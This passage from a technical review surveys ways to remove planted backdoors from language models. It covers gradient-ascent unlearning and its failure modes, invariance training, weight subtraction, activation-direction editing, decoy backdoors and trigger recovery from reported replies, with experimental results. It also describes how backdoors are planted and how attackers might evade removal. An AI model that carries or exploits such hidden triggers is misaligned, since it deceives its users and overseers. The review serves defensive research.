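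Dampening also has trouble with subtler poison. Even with a complete list of the poisoned examples, Pawelczyk and colleagues found no setting of SSD that removed the traces of random noise from ResNet-18. They think their result differs from Goel and colleagues' because their own poison was more adversarial. They didn't report a test of SSD on GPT-2, so it is unknown whether dampening would have removed the "Disney" backdoor.

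### Larger language models

Tests on newer language models are more encouraging, but still show a large gap between unlearning and retraining. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) fine-tuned nine models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3, to summarise documents. They poisoned the training summaries, for instance by reversing their sentiment or adding toxic language. Their defence had to identify the poisoned examples itself, by looking for examples with an unusually strong influence on the model and then checking them for signs of poisoning, such as a positive article paired with a negative summary.

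Gradient ascent on the detected examples removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average and barely affected the quality of the model's summaries. The researchers limited it to 50 small steps and checked every ten steps that the model still wrote good summaries. But the poison had no trigger and affected summaries of ordinary documents, so the defender could see the problem and measure the improvement, which isn't possible with a hidden backdoor.

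In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) inserted trigger phrases into about 10% of the examples in an instruction dataset and replaced their answers with irrelevant science fiction. The defender knew roughly 40 of the 799 poisoned examples (5%) and had three times as many clean ones. Every method, including retraining on the cleaned dataset, trained only an adapter.

RapidUn combines gradient ascent on the poisoned examples with ordinary training on the clean ones. It first estimates how much each known example affects the others, then gives more weight to the poisoned examples whose removal should do the most good and the least harm. LoReUn, a competing method, sets these weights according to the loss. The ASRs were:

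| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 84.4% | 62.5% |
| Training on the small clean set alone | 86.0% | 66.5% |
| Gradient ascent plus clean training | 25.3% | 38.4% |
| LoReUn | 21.4% | 41.4% |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 22.4% |
| Retraining without any of the poison | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Clean examples alone again did nothing, but adding even 40 poisoned ones made a big difference. Gradient ascent worked much better here than Pawelczyk and colleagues reported. The models, payloads and amounts of poison all differ, so it isn't clear which difference made the backdoor easier to suppress.

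The results were much worse on a larger dataset of 57,000 examples. RapidUn took 8 minutes, compared with 10 hours for retraining, but lowered Llama's attack success rate (ASR) by only 29 percentage points. Retraining lowered it by 96.7 points, so the ASR must have started at 96.7% or more, and at least two thirds of triggered prompts still produced the payload after RapidUn. Plain gradient ascent with clean training lowered the ASR by just 9 points.

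A model can still give wrong answers when the trigger is present, even after a large fall in the attack success rate (ASR). *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that gradient ascent can make the model replace the attacker's answer with a different wrong one.

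## Why gradient ascent misses its target

Gradient ascent trains on the poisoned examples, so it can change weights that clean training leaves unchanged. Yet it didn't remove the "Disney" backdoor in the comparison of eight methods, and in the RapidUn tests at least a quarter of triggered prompts still produced the payload after ascent combined with clean training. This is partly because ascent pushes the model away from the payload without training it towards a normal answer, and partly because ascent has no built-in stopping point.

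### An objective with no end point

Developers usually combine ascent with ordinary training on clean examples, to keep the model from losing its other abilities. Chapagain and colleagues, in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, write the quantity that training then minimises as

total = average loss on clean examples − average loss on poisoned examples

A high loss on a poisoned example means the model assigns the attacker's response a low probability. The objective doesn't include the correct response to the triggered input. Three models that do equally well on clean data can therefore have the same objective value even if, on triggered inputs, one answers normally, one gives a new wrong answer, and one writes nonsense.

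The clean loss can't fall below zero, but the loss on a poisoned example is −log p, where p is the probability of the attacker's response, and this has no upper limit. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) concludes that ascent therefore has no natural stopping criterion. The poisoned loss is 4.6 when p is 1%, 13.8 when p is one in a million and 27.6 when p is one in a trillion. Going from a millionth to a trillionth makes no practical difference to the model's behaviour, but it lowers the total by 13.8. Raising the clean loss per token by a tenth of that amount would quadruple the model's perplexity on ordinary text, and the total would still fall.

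Gradient ascent also takes larger steps as the payload becomes less likely. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the model gets closer to the desired answer. In ascent, the gradient on the payload's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the payload's probability. This factor is 0.02 when p is 98% and 0.99 when p has dropped to 1%. A well-learned backdoor therefore barely changes at first, and the largest changes to the model come after the payload has stopped appearing.

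In principle, a developer could stop when the loss on the poisoned examples matches that of a retrained model, but finding that value requires retraining. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as the "missing targets" problem and adds that models unlearn examples at different rates, so each example may need its own stopping value. A high loss on the forget set doesn't by itself show that unlearning has worked. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a whole class of images should fail on that class, while a model retrained without some random clean images should do about as well on them as before. With poisoned examples, the retrained model should find the attacker's answers unlikely, so some ascent is justified, but the method doesn't show how much.

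Newer versions of ascent weaken the push as unlearning proceeds. Zhao and colleagues' robust gradient ascent (RGA) uses a changing penalty that reduces the strength of the ascent, and it also keeps the model close to a clean base model. Another version, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the response's current probability with its original one. From the formula for NPO in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), it follows that NPO multiplies the ascent step for each example by

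2 × r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = current probability / original probability

The constant β controls how quickly the push away from the payload fades. With β = 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start and 0.02 once the payload is a hundred times less likely than before. This helps with stopping, but the steps still move the model away from the payload without directing it towards any particular output.

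### Trigger shifting

A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, lowering one must raise others. Chapagain and colleagues show which ones by taking the gradient of the loss on a poisoned example with respect to the scores:

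- for the attacker's class, p − 1
- for any other class k, p_k

Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of the loss gradient to the class scores. This lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises every other class's score in proportion to its current probability, whether or not that class is the right answer.

Take a triggered input to which a backdoored model gives a probability of 0.98 for the attacker's class, 0.015 for another wrong class and 0.005 for the right one. With a step size of 1, the first update lowers the attacker's score by 0.02 and raises the others by 0.015 and 0.005. The wrong runner-up gains three times as much as the right answer, and its larger probability then earns it a larger share of the next update. Continuing in very small steps produces these probabilities:

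| Attacker's class | Wrong runner-up | Right class |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 46.7% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

By the third row, the attack success rate (ASR) for inputs like this one would be zero, but the model would still misclassify nearly all of them. Deleting the attacker's class and rescaling the other two would have been better, since it would have given the right class a 25% probability.

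The right class gains probability at first, then loses almost all of that gain. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Ascent moves probability from all the less likely outputs to the most likely one that remains, and the effect gets stronger as the target becomes less likely. Running ascent for longer as a precaution can therefore make the result worse.

Zhao and colleagues named this outcome trigger shifting, because the trigger still controls the answer but now leads to a different class. The calculation above assumes that training can set the scores directly for one input. In a real network, many triggered inputs share the same weights, and their runners-up may differ. Zhao and colleagues argue that the remaining classes then compete for the link with the trigger, and that one wins because gradient steps follow the steepest direction.

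When a model chooses between two classes, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other. Suppose a backdoor makes a model label negative film reviews positive when they contain a trigger. Gradient ascent on the poisoned reviews pushes the model towards "negative", which is the correct label for them, so a test that uses only negative reviews with the trigger will show a perfect repair. But if the ascent goes too far, the model will associate the trigger with "negative" and mislabel positive reviews that contain it.

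Chapagain and colleagues test for this by inserting the trigger into test texts of every class, keeping the correct labels, and comparing the model's accuracy with that of a retrained model. In one experiment, Llama-2 had learned to associate a rare sentence structure with positive reviews. NPO cut the share of triggered negative reviews misclassified as positive from 93% to 6%, but accuracy on all triggered reviews was only 66.9%, compared with 79.0% for the retrained model. About half the test reviews were positive, so the model must have misclassified roughly 60% of the triggered positive reviews as negative. The rare sentence structure itself accounts for some of these errors, since the retrained model also misclassified a fifth of the triggered reviews. The standard deviation across the three runs was 14 percentage points, so the size of the shift is very uncertain.

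### The same problem in generated text

A language model also uses the softmax function when choosing each token. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that any method that lowers the probability of a particular response can only move that probability to other responses, some of which will mean the same thing.

Li and colleagues found that probability moved to paraphrases when they made Llama 3.2 1B unlearn facts about invented people. The model had learned that the writer Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After negative preference optimization (NPO), the probability score for that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of word overlap with it fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But when asked about the writer's language, the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." The researchers think this happened because paraphrases were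 already the most likely alternatives.

After plain gradient ascent, the same model instead kept repeating the word "always" when asked about the professions of another person's parents. All three automatic measures of remaining knowledge fell to zero, which would normally count as complete success. The formula for ascent can leave such a collapse unpenalised because it penalises only the original answer.

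A backdoor's equivalent of a paraphrase would be a payload in slightly different words. A model trained not to write one insulting sentence after the trigger might write another, and a model trained away from particular harmful answers might comply in new words. Gibberish would be especially hard to remove with ascent, because making some nonsense strings unlikely leaves countless others. These outcomes are plausible, but the measurements so far come from other settings. Li and colleagues studied facts without triggers, while Chapagain and colleagues tested only text classification and left generation to future work. Nobody appears to have measured how often ascent replaces one payload with another in generated text.

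### When ascent moves away from the retrained model

The inputs in the forget set cause a separate problem from the answers, because these inputs usually have a lot in common with those in the retain set.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyse this with logistic regression, in a simplified setting that lets them solve for the weight of one feature at a time. The loss includes a penalty λ on large weights. Let s_D, s_R and s_F be the shares of examples with the feature in the full dataset, the retain set and the forget set. Their solutions then amount to

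original weight = W(s_D / λ)

retrained weight = W(s_R / λ)

weight after ascent and clean training = W((s_R − s_F) / λ)

where W is the Lambert function. W(x) is the number w for which w × e^w = x, and for positive x it rises as x rises. The more common a feature is, the larger its weight.

Suppose 200 of 900 retained examples and 10 of 100 forgotten examples share a feature, and λ = 0.1.

| Model | Share | Share / λ | Weight |
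|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210/1,000 = 0.210 | 2.10 | 0.875 |
| Retrained | 200/900 = 0.222 | 2.22 | 0.902 |
| After ascent | 200/900 − 10/100 = 0.122 | 1.22 | 0.643 |

The feature is rarer in the forget set than elsewhere, so deleting the forget set makes it slightly more common in the remaining data, and its weight should rise a little. Gradient ascent lowers the weight instead, because doing so increases the loss on the ten forgotten examples. The resulting weight is almost ten times as far from the retrained weight as the original was.

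Stopping early doesn't help here, because the weight should go up and every step lowers it. Doing nothing would leave the model closer to the retrained one. With these numbers, the same thing happens whenever between 3 and 22 of the 100 forgotten examples have the feature.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also show that later training on the retain set can't always repair the damage. In another small example, four identical data points have the same label, and the developer wants to forget two of them. Retraining without those two would keep the others. In the combined objective, however, the two forgotten points exactly cancel the two retained ones, so the model trains as if all four had been removed. It then learns a rule that misclassifies the two retained points. Because this rule is a local minimum of the loss, ordinary training in small steps can't move the model away from it.

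The paper also tested gradient ascent on image classifiers, comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones for each forget set. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. When the forget set consisted of images with an especially strong influence on the model, no run showed any sign of unlearning. But the paper studies only logistic regression and image classifiers, and its forget sets contained ordinary examples instead of backdoors. A model retrained without a random set of clean images should do about as well on them as on new images, so unlearning should not make the model fail on them. This objection is weaker for poisoned examples, whose labels the model should not reproduce.

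### Shared features and the trigger

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute gradient ascent's failures to how much the poisoned and clean examples share. Pawelczyk and colleagues' direction test seems to conflict with that explanation. In their linear regression, the change needed to remove the poison was almost at right angles to the updates from clean data, which suggests that the two sets share little.

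A triggered example can share much of its content with clean examples. A film review with a trigger phrase is mostly ordinary words, which also occur in thousands of clean reviews, but the link between the trigger phrase and the attacker's label occurs only in poisoned ones. Clean training produces gradients for the ordinary words and none for that link, so it can't weaken the link. Gradient ascent on triggered examples produces gradients for both, so it can weaken the link, but it also changes the weights for ordinary words, which should have stayed roughly the same.

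Suppose the simple classifier with a trigger feature receives a triggered request with nine ordinary features and the trigger, all equal to 1. The gradient for each weight is the prediction error times the feature, so an ascent step lowers all ten weights by the same amount. The trigger's weight accounts for only a tenth of the fall in the score. Training on the clean examples in the retain set then has to restore the other nine weights, and how well it does so depends on how thoroughly those examples cover the nine features.

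In the logistic regression, suppose the trigger's own feature is in all 100 forgotten examples and none of the 900 retained ones, again with λ = 0.1. Its original weight is W(1), or 0.567, and its retrained weight is zero. Ascent moves the weight in the right direction this time, which is down. But the share in the formula is now 0 − 1, and no weight satisfies the equation, so the weight passes zero and keeps falling. A negative weight makes the trigger count against the attacker's class and in favour of the other one, which is trigger shifting in a model with two classes.

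Gradient ascent can therefore push a shared feature in the wrong direction from the first step, while pushing the trigger in the right direction but too far. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it remains untested on a backdoored language model.

### When ascent works

Ascent can also move probability to the right class. If the right class in the three-class example instead started at 1.5% and the other wrong class at 0.5%, the right class would have 98.3% when the attacker's class reached 1%. This is realistic because the rest of the input still supports the right answer and may well make it the second most likely class. Ascent should work best when the backdoor overrides a judgement the model would otherwise make correctly, and when the developer stops soon after the payload disappears.

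RGA and NPO, the versions of ascent with a fading push, had considerable success in Chapagain and colleagues' tests on five models, three classification tasks and three kinds of trigger. In 43 of the 45 combinations, the better of the two came within about five percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy on triggered texts. Plain ascent was never the best of the three methods. These figures somewhat overstate how well ascent would work in practice, because they show only the best version for each combination, and a developer without a retrained model couldn't know which one to choose.

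RGA failed worst on Mistral 7B when the model sorted news articles into four classes and the trigger was a rare sentence structure. After RGA, the model's accuracy on triggered articles was 45.9%, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model, and it still gave the attacker's label to 68.6% of the triggered articles from other classes. Training the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger did no better in this case, which suggests that ascent wasn't the only problem. The defence first had to identify the poisoned examples by itself, and Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how many it identified correctly.

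The quality of the forget set also mattered for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Brief ascent worked with real triggered examples, but *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* reports that it often did too much damage when the defender had only a reconstructed trigger. Ascent also worked on Thota and Nilizadeh's document summaries, where the poison had no trigger and its effects were easy to see.

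Choosing the stopping point after seeing the results can make ascent look better than it is. When Mavrothalassitis and colleagues unlearned ten random images, some runs appeared to succeed without breaking the model, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point. They call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion", because a developer with no retrained model for comparison couldn't have picked those runs. On another forget set, some runs that alternated ascent with clean training also made progress, but they used about a quarter as much compute as retraining to forget only 0.2% of the data.

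Gradient ascent lacks both a target response and a stopping point, and the target is easier to supply. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) adds safe answers to the forget examples, so each update moves the model partly towards an acceptable response and partly away from the old one. For a known backdoor, a developer can write a safe answer by removing the trigger from a poisoned input and responding to the rest.

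## Methods that remove backdoors with and without the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model on the correct response to it, which gradient ascent never does. Without the trigger, the developer needs a substitute, such as a deliberately planted second backdoor or a single reported harmful reply. Both kinds of method have brought attack success rates (ASRs) close to zero in tests, though mostly against attackers who hadn't tried to make their backdoors hard to remove.

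### Training on triggered inputs

The simplest remedy is to insert the trigger into ordinary text and train the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there. In the runs by Bouger and colleagues described earlier, 20 training steps with a total of about 200 triggered passages largely suppressed a backdoor. Scores on three general benchmarks mostly stayed within a point of the scores of a control model trained only on clean text.

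The triggered examples have to cover the situations in which the backdoor works. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) gave two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, backdoors with three payloads: an insult, a refusal to help, and a secret access key that the model wrote into program code. The key appeared only when the prompt contained the trigger and asked for code.

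They then trained the models on 100 everyday instructions containing the trigger, paired with normal answers. This lowered the ASR to 1% or less for the insult and the refusal, but the access key still appeared in 84% to 91.5% of triggered requests for code. The access-key backdoor probably remained because the poisoned dataset had already taught the models to answer everyday instructions normally when the trigger was present, so the new examples had almost nothing to correct. Training on triggered requests for code would probably have worked better, but a developer would first have to realise that the payload depended on the task.

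Chapagain and colleagues' answer to trigger shifting is to train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. In outline, such invariance training minimises

loss on clean examples + μ × difference between the model's answers to x and to g(x, t)

where g(x, t) is the input x with the trigger t in it, and μ sets how much consistency matters. The consistency term gives each triggered input a definite target, which is whatever the model answers when the trigger is absent. The clean loss is also necessary, because a model that gave the attacker's answer in both cases would be perfectly consistent.

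Invariance training needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the trigger. These are easy to make when the trigger is an inserted phrase, but harder when it is a writing style or sentence structure, because rewriting the text may change more than the trigger. This might partly explain why invariance training did no better than ascent on Mistral 7B when a rare sentence structure made the model mislabel news articles.

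### Subtracting a weight direction

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, the study of the image-and-caption model CLIP, removes a backdoor by first strengthening it:

1. Make a copy of the backdoored model, whose weights are θ_b.
2. Fine-tune the copy on triggered examples with the attacker's labels, which gives new weights θ_t.
3. Subtract a multiple of the change from the original weights: θ_new = θ_b − α × (θ_t − θ_b).

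If the extra training moved one weight from 10 to 12, then α = 5 would reduce it to 10 − 5 × 2 = 0. Weights that the extra training did not change would keep their values. The method therefore depends on the backdoor using a direction in the weights that ordinary tasks mostly don't use.

With the real trigger, subtraction removed the backdoors almost completely and kept 96% of clean accuracy on average. Gradient ascent also worked on CLIP when stopped early enough. Subtraction is easier to control because it moves the weights along one fixed line, so a developer can try several values of α and keep the best. Subtraction also worked with reconstructed triggers, while gradient ascent often did too much damage with them.

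CLIP chooses among labels instead of writing text, so these results may not carry over to chatbots. In the Gaperon language models, the triggers partly use the attention heads that normally control the output language, so subtracting such a backdoor could harm ordinary abilities more than it does in CLIP.

### Blocking an activation direction

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits a language model's weights without any further training. It aims to stop the network from producing the change in activations that leads to the payload:

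1. Run the model on 100 prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer, average the activations over the response and take the difference between the two averages. After a small adjustment, this gives the backdoor direction b, scaled to a length of 1.
2. Compare 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests in a similar way to find four directions associated with refusal.
3. Edit the attention and MLP output weights in layers 12 to 34 so that they add nothing along b, while leaving what they add along the refusal directions unchanged.
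4. Work through the layers in order and correct each one slightly, because edits to earlier layers change the activations that later layers receive.

The third step is called weight orthogonalisation, because it makes the outputs orthogonal, or at right angles, to b. The formula is

W_new = W − u × (b · W) / |u|²

where W is a matrix of output weights, b · W is what those weights add along b, and u is the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions.

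A two-dimensional example shows why the method uses u. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and b be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a component adds (2, 1) to the residual stream. The amount along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Simply subtracting it gives

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

This has nothing along b, but the refusal part has dropped from 2 to 0.8. With u = (0, 0.8), the result is

(2, 1) − 2 × (0, 0.8) / 0.64 = (2, −1.5)

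This also has no component along b, and its refusal component is still 2. However, it requires a larger change in the other dimension, and that change grows as b gets closer to the refusal direction.

When Kim and colleagues removed the insult backdoor from Gemma without protecting refusals, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply rose by 14 percentage points. With NEEDLE, which protects them, it rose by 5.8 points.

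These are the ASRs when the trigger was the word "BadMagic":

| Payload | Model | No defence | Clean training | Training on triggered everyday prompts | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Gemma | 100% | 22.5% | 0% | 3% |
| Insult | Qwen | 100% | 3.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Refusal | Gemma | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Refusal | Qwen | 97.5% | 92% | 0.5% | 11.5% |
| Access key | Gemma | 98.5% | 98% | 84% | 0% |
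| Access key | Qwen | 99% | 98.5% | 85.5% | 0% |

The insult backdoor is a weak test of a defence, since 100 clean examples removed most of it. NEEDLE's best result is on the access key, which survived both kinds of training. NEEDLE did worst on the refusal payload in Qwen, where the ASR was still 15.5% with another trigger. The backdoor direction for this payload overlaps heavily with the refusal directions that NEEDLE protects, so it is difficult to remove the backdoor direction and keep the refusal directions.

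Across six attacks on each model, NEEDLE reduced the average ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5% in Qwen. Benchmark scores fell by less than 1% on average. NEEDLE also worked on a Gemma model with 12 billion weights and on backdoors planted by training all the weights instead of an adapter. A single direction per layer apparently carried most of each backdoor. But Kim and colleagues tested only short, explicit triggers and left attacks designed to evade the method to future work.

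NEEDLE also can't remove anything that the embeddings or the first 11 layers add along the backdoor direction. When Kim and colleagues edited all 34 layers of Gemma, the ASR for the insult fell from 3% to zero, but the average loss on benchmarks rose from 0.2% to about 4%. An attacker with direct control of the weights might exploit this limitation by putting more of the backdoor in the embeddings or early layers.

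### Planting and removing a decoy

A developer who doesn't know the hidden trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then remove it in the hope of removing the hidden one too. Iwahana and colleagues tested this on chat models with hidden backdoors that removed refusals. They assumed that the developer knows the payload but not the trigger. For a model that already has a backdoor, the procedure is:

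1. Insert the decoy trigger, "BadMagic", into 200 harmful requests and pair them with harmful answers. Fine-tune the model on these examples, along with 200 harmful requests that have no trigger and receive refusals.
2. Fine-tune the model again on 200 harmful requests with the decoy trigger, this time paired with refusals.

The developer never trains on the hidden trigger, yet its ASR fell sharply in all three models:

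| Hidden trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% → 1.0% | 84.8% → 1.0% | 77.8% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% → 7.1% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% → 2.0% | 74.7% → 1.0% | 54.5% → 0% |

The two steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same or rose slightly in Llama, but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 in Mistral. Developers can also mix the decoy examples into their training data as a precaution. Used this way, the method removed three hidden backdoors at once and worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

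The second step trains the model only on refusals, so it might simply make the model refuse more. Iwahana and colleagues partly ruled this out by training Llama on refusals without planting a decoy, which left ASRs of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% for the three hidden triggers. A stricter control would use refusals that contain "BadMagic", also without planting the decoy.

In a test that avoids the question of refusals, the hidden trigger made the model answer mathematics problems incorrectly. Removing a decoy with the same payload raised Llama's accuracy on triggered problems from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% on problems without a trigger. The model was solving the problems again rather than switching to different wrong answers.

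The decoy worked much less well when its payload didn't match the hidden backdoor's. Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed a decoy that made the model write an insult, while the hidden backdoor suppressed refusals. The hidden backdoor's ASR fell from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% in Qwen, but rose by one point in Mistral. A developer who guesses the wrong payload could remove the decoy completely and leave a dangerous backdoor in place. Planting several decoys with different payloads might help, but nobody can list every payload an attacker might choose.

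### Why removal can spread

Iwahana and colleagues explain the transfer by similarities in how backdoors change the model's activations. Let h_ℓ(x) be the activation at layer ℓ for the last token of the input x. The trigger-activated change, or TAC, is the average difference that a trigger t makes:

TAC_ℓ(t) = average over x of [h_ℓ(g(x, t)) − h_ℓ(x)]

They compare two triggers with the cosine similarity of their TACs:

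similarity_ℓ(t₁, t₂) = TAC_ℓ(t₁) · TAC_ℓ(t₂) / (|TAC_ℓ(t₁)| × |TAC_ℓ(t₂)|)

As before, 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. For backdoors that removed refusals, the similarity in the middle and later layers was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and usually 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types, such as a random string and a writing style.

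Two triggers might have similar TACs only because they produce similar replies. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues used a gradient search to find a jailbreak string that was not a planted trigger. They selected 16 requests for which the jailbreak, the decoy trigger and the hidden trigger all drew nearly the same reply. The TACs of the two planted triggers were still more similar to each other than either was to the jailbreak's. This supports the idea of a shared mechanism, but the model had learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have made them more alike than a hidden backdoor and a decoy planted later would be.

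Bouger and colleagues measured similarity between removals instead of triggers. They worked with models that each contained eight backdoors, removed one at a time, and tested the other seven. For each attention head and MLP, they measured how far a removal moved its activation on inputs that contain a given trigger. The resulting list of distances is the removal's shift profile. Their cross activation shift distance (CASD) compares two such profiles:

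CASD = Σ |shift caused by removal A − shift caused by removal B|, summed over all heads and MLPs

Suppose a network has three components, and each removal is tested on inputs with the French trigger. Removing the French backdoor shifts the components by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.50. Removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.40, so the CASD between the two removals is 0.05 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.15. If removing a third backdoor shifts them by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.10, its CASD from the French removal is 0.73. Removing the German backdoor would be much more likely than removing the third to suppress the French backdoor as well.

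In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the German backdoor or one that controlled capital letters suppressed the French backdoor. Training on clean data for the same number of steps did not. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was around 0.9 across the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. The ASR usually stayed high until the CASD fell below some threshold, then dropped quickly.

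These correlations don't prove that similar shifts cause the transfer. Once a removal has suppressed the French payload, the activations on French-triggered inputs tend to look normal again, as they do after removing the French backdoor directly. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals could move the activations in different directions and still have a CASD of zero. A developer can't compute CASD or TAC similarity for a hidden backdoor without its trigger, and so can't use either measure to predict whether a decoy will work.

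Two of Bouger and colleagues' backdoors, which made the model write the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", mostly survived when other backdoors were removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing backdoors of other kinds left the attack success rate (ASR) of both near 100%, and the other models showed the same pattern. Removal transferred unevenly even between the two name backdoors. The researchers suggest that fixed sentences may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other payloads.

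A decoy can, however, remove a backdoor that writes a fixed sentence. In Mistral, Iwahana and colleagues used a decoy with the same payload to reduce the attack success rate of a hidden backdoor that wrote "You are stupid" from 100% to 1.5%. Payloads seem to need to match more closely for a fixed sentence than for a general behaviour such as changing the language, which is a problem for defenders because they are unlikely to guess an attacker's exact sentence.

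Bouger and colleagues found some transfer between quite different payloads, which Iwahana and colleagues did not. All eight of the triggers Bouger and colleagues used consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such group of words. In one test, they changed the trigger of a backdoor for positive writing to a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. They note that transfer between these two backdoors wasn't especially strong even before the change.

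The Gaperon results come closest to a realistic use of decoys. The French and German triggers date from Gaperon's pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors later. Removing the added backdoor that made the model write in lower case also reduced the ASRs of the two older triggers. A decoy can therefore affect a backdoor from a much earlier stage of training, at least when the payloads are harmless and the triggers look alike.

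### Starting from one reported failure

Sometimes a developer learns of a backdoor because somebody reports a harmful reply. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the trigger in a single prompt and then remove the backdoor. Finding the trigger this way is much easier than reconstructing it from nothing, because the prompt already contains it.

Let x be the reported prompt and r the harmful reply. Patcher computes the loss on r and measures how strongly it depends on each token of the prompt:

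score of token i = length of the gradient of −log p(r | x) with respect to the embedding of token i

It then sorts the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring ones as the trigger. With models trained partly on film reviews, 82% to 89% of the tokens it selected belonged to the real trigger, and it found 91% to 97% of the trigger's tokens.

For the repair, the developer needs 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts known to be clean. Patcher inserts the suspected trigger into the harmful prompts at random positions, keeping its parts in order, and trains the model with the objective

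total = loss on refusals of harmful prompts, with and without the trigger
+ change in the model's predictions on harmful prompts without the trigger
+ change in its predictions on harmless prompts

The two "change" terms measure how much the new model's next-token probabilities differ from the backdoored model's. The backdoored model is a useful reference because the attacker trained it to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

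Gao and colleagues tested five attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, each combined with four ordinary tasks. The repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from between 91% and 99% to at most 5%, while accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell by no more than five percentage points. In the film-review tests, the ASR stayed between 88% and 96% when they left out the triggered examples. When they kept those examples but dropped both "change" terms, the ASR fell to 5% or less, but accuracy dropped to 49%, no better than guessing.

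They also tested five attacks designed by someone who knows how Patcher works:

- The trigger can appear anywhere in the prompt.
- Line breaks or hashtags separate the words of the trigger.
- The trigger is a described scenario instead of a fixed phrase.
- The backdoor works only for some kinds of harmful request, such as financial crime.
- Either a random trigger or a combination of other triggers activates the backdoor.

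The repair reduced the ASRs from between 72% and 97% to no more than 2%. For the last attack, the reported prompt contained both kinds of trigger, and Patcher needed two rounds to remove them. These are the most thorough adaptive tests of any method in this section, but none of the attackers trained the model to make the trigger's gradients small, which might prevent Patcher from finding it. Gao and colleagues also exclude attackers who control the training process and could hide a backdoor in the embeddings or edit the weights directly.

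Patcher depends on somebody reporting the failure. An attacker who uses a secret trigger to get harmful answers has no reason to report them, so the operator would have to notice the exchange in its logs. Reports are more likely when the payload harms honest users. Gao and colleagues tested one such case, a trigger that made a coding model add code to delete the user's files. In tests on code generation, Patcher reduced the attack success rate to around 1% with little effect on how often the programs worked.

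### Removal without the trigger or the payload

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim, 2026) describes a method for removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger or payload, and without a clean copy of the model for comparison. The method plants several practice backdoors in copies of the suspect model and looks for changes in the weights that recur across them. It then suppresses the parts of the MLPs where those changes are concentrated and repairs the model with clean training.

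Kim and colleagues tested this method against their own. They trained six pairs of models, each with one clean and one backdoored version, using triggers and payloads that differed from the hidden ones. They then used the differences to select 35% of the MLPs' internal units for suppression, and repaired the model with 200 clean examples. The remaining ASRs for the hidden backdoors were:

| Payload | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
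|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.5% to 15% | 0% to 2% |
| Refusal | 71.5% to 96.5% | 3% to 54.5% |
| Access key | 12.5% to 29.5% | 33% to 74% |

The two figures in each cell are for different triggers. The method worked well on the insult, which clean training also largely removed, but was unreliable on the other payloads. The comparison may understate what the method can do, because it comes from researchers who were proposing a competing method and had to adapt Li and Kim's software to these models. It still shows that the changes shared by the practice backdoors didn't reliably include the ones that mattered for the hidden backdoor.

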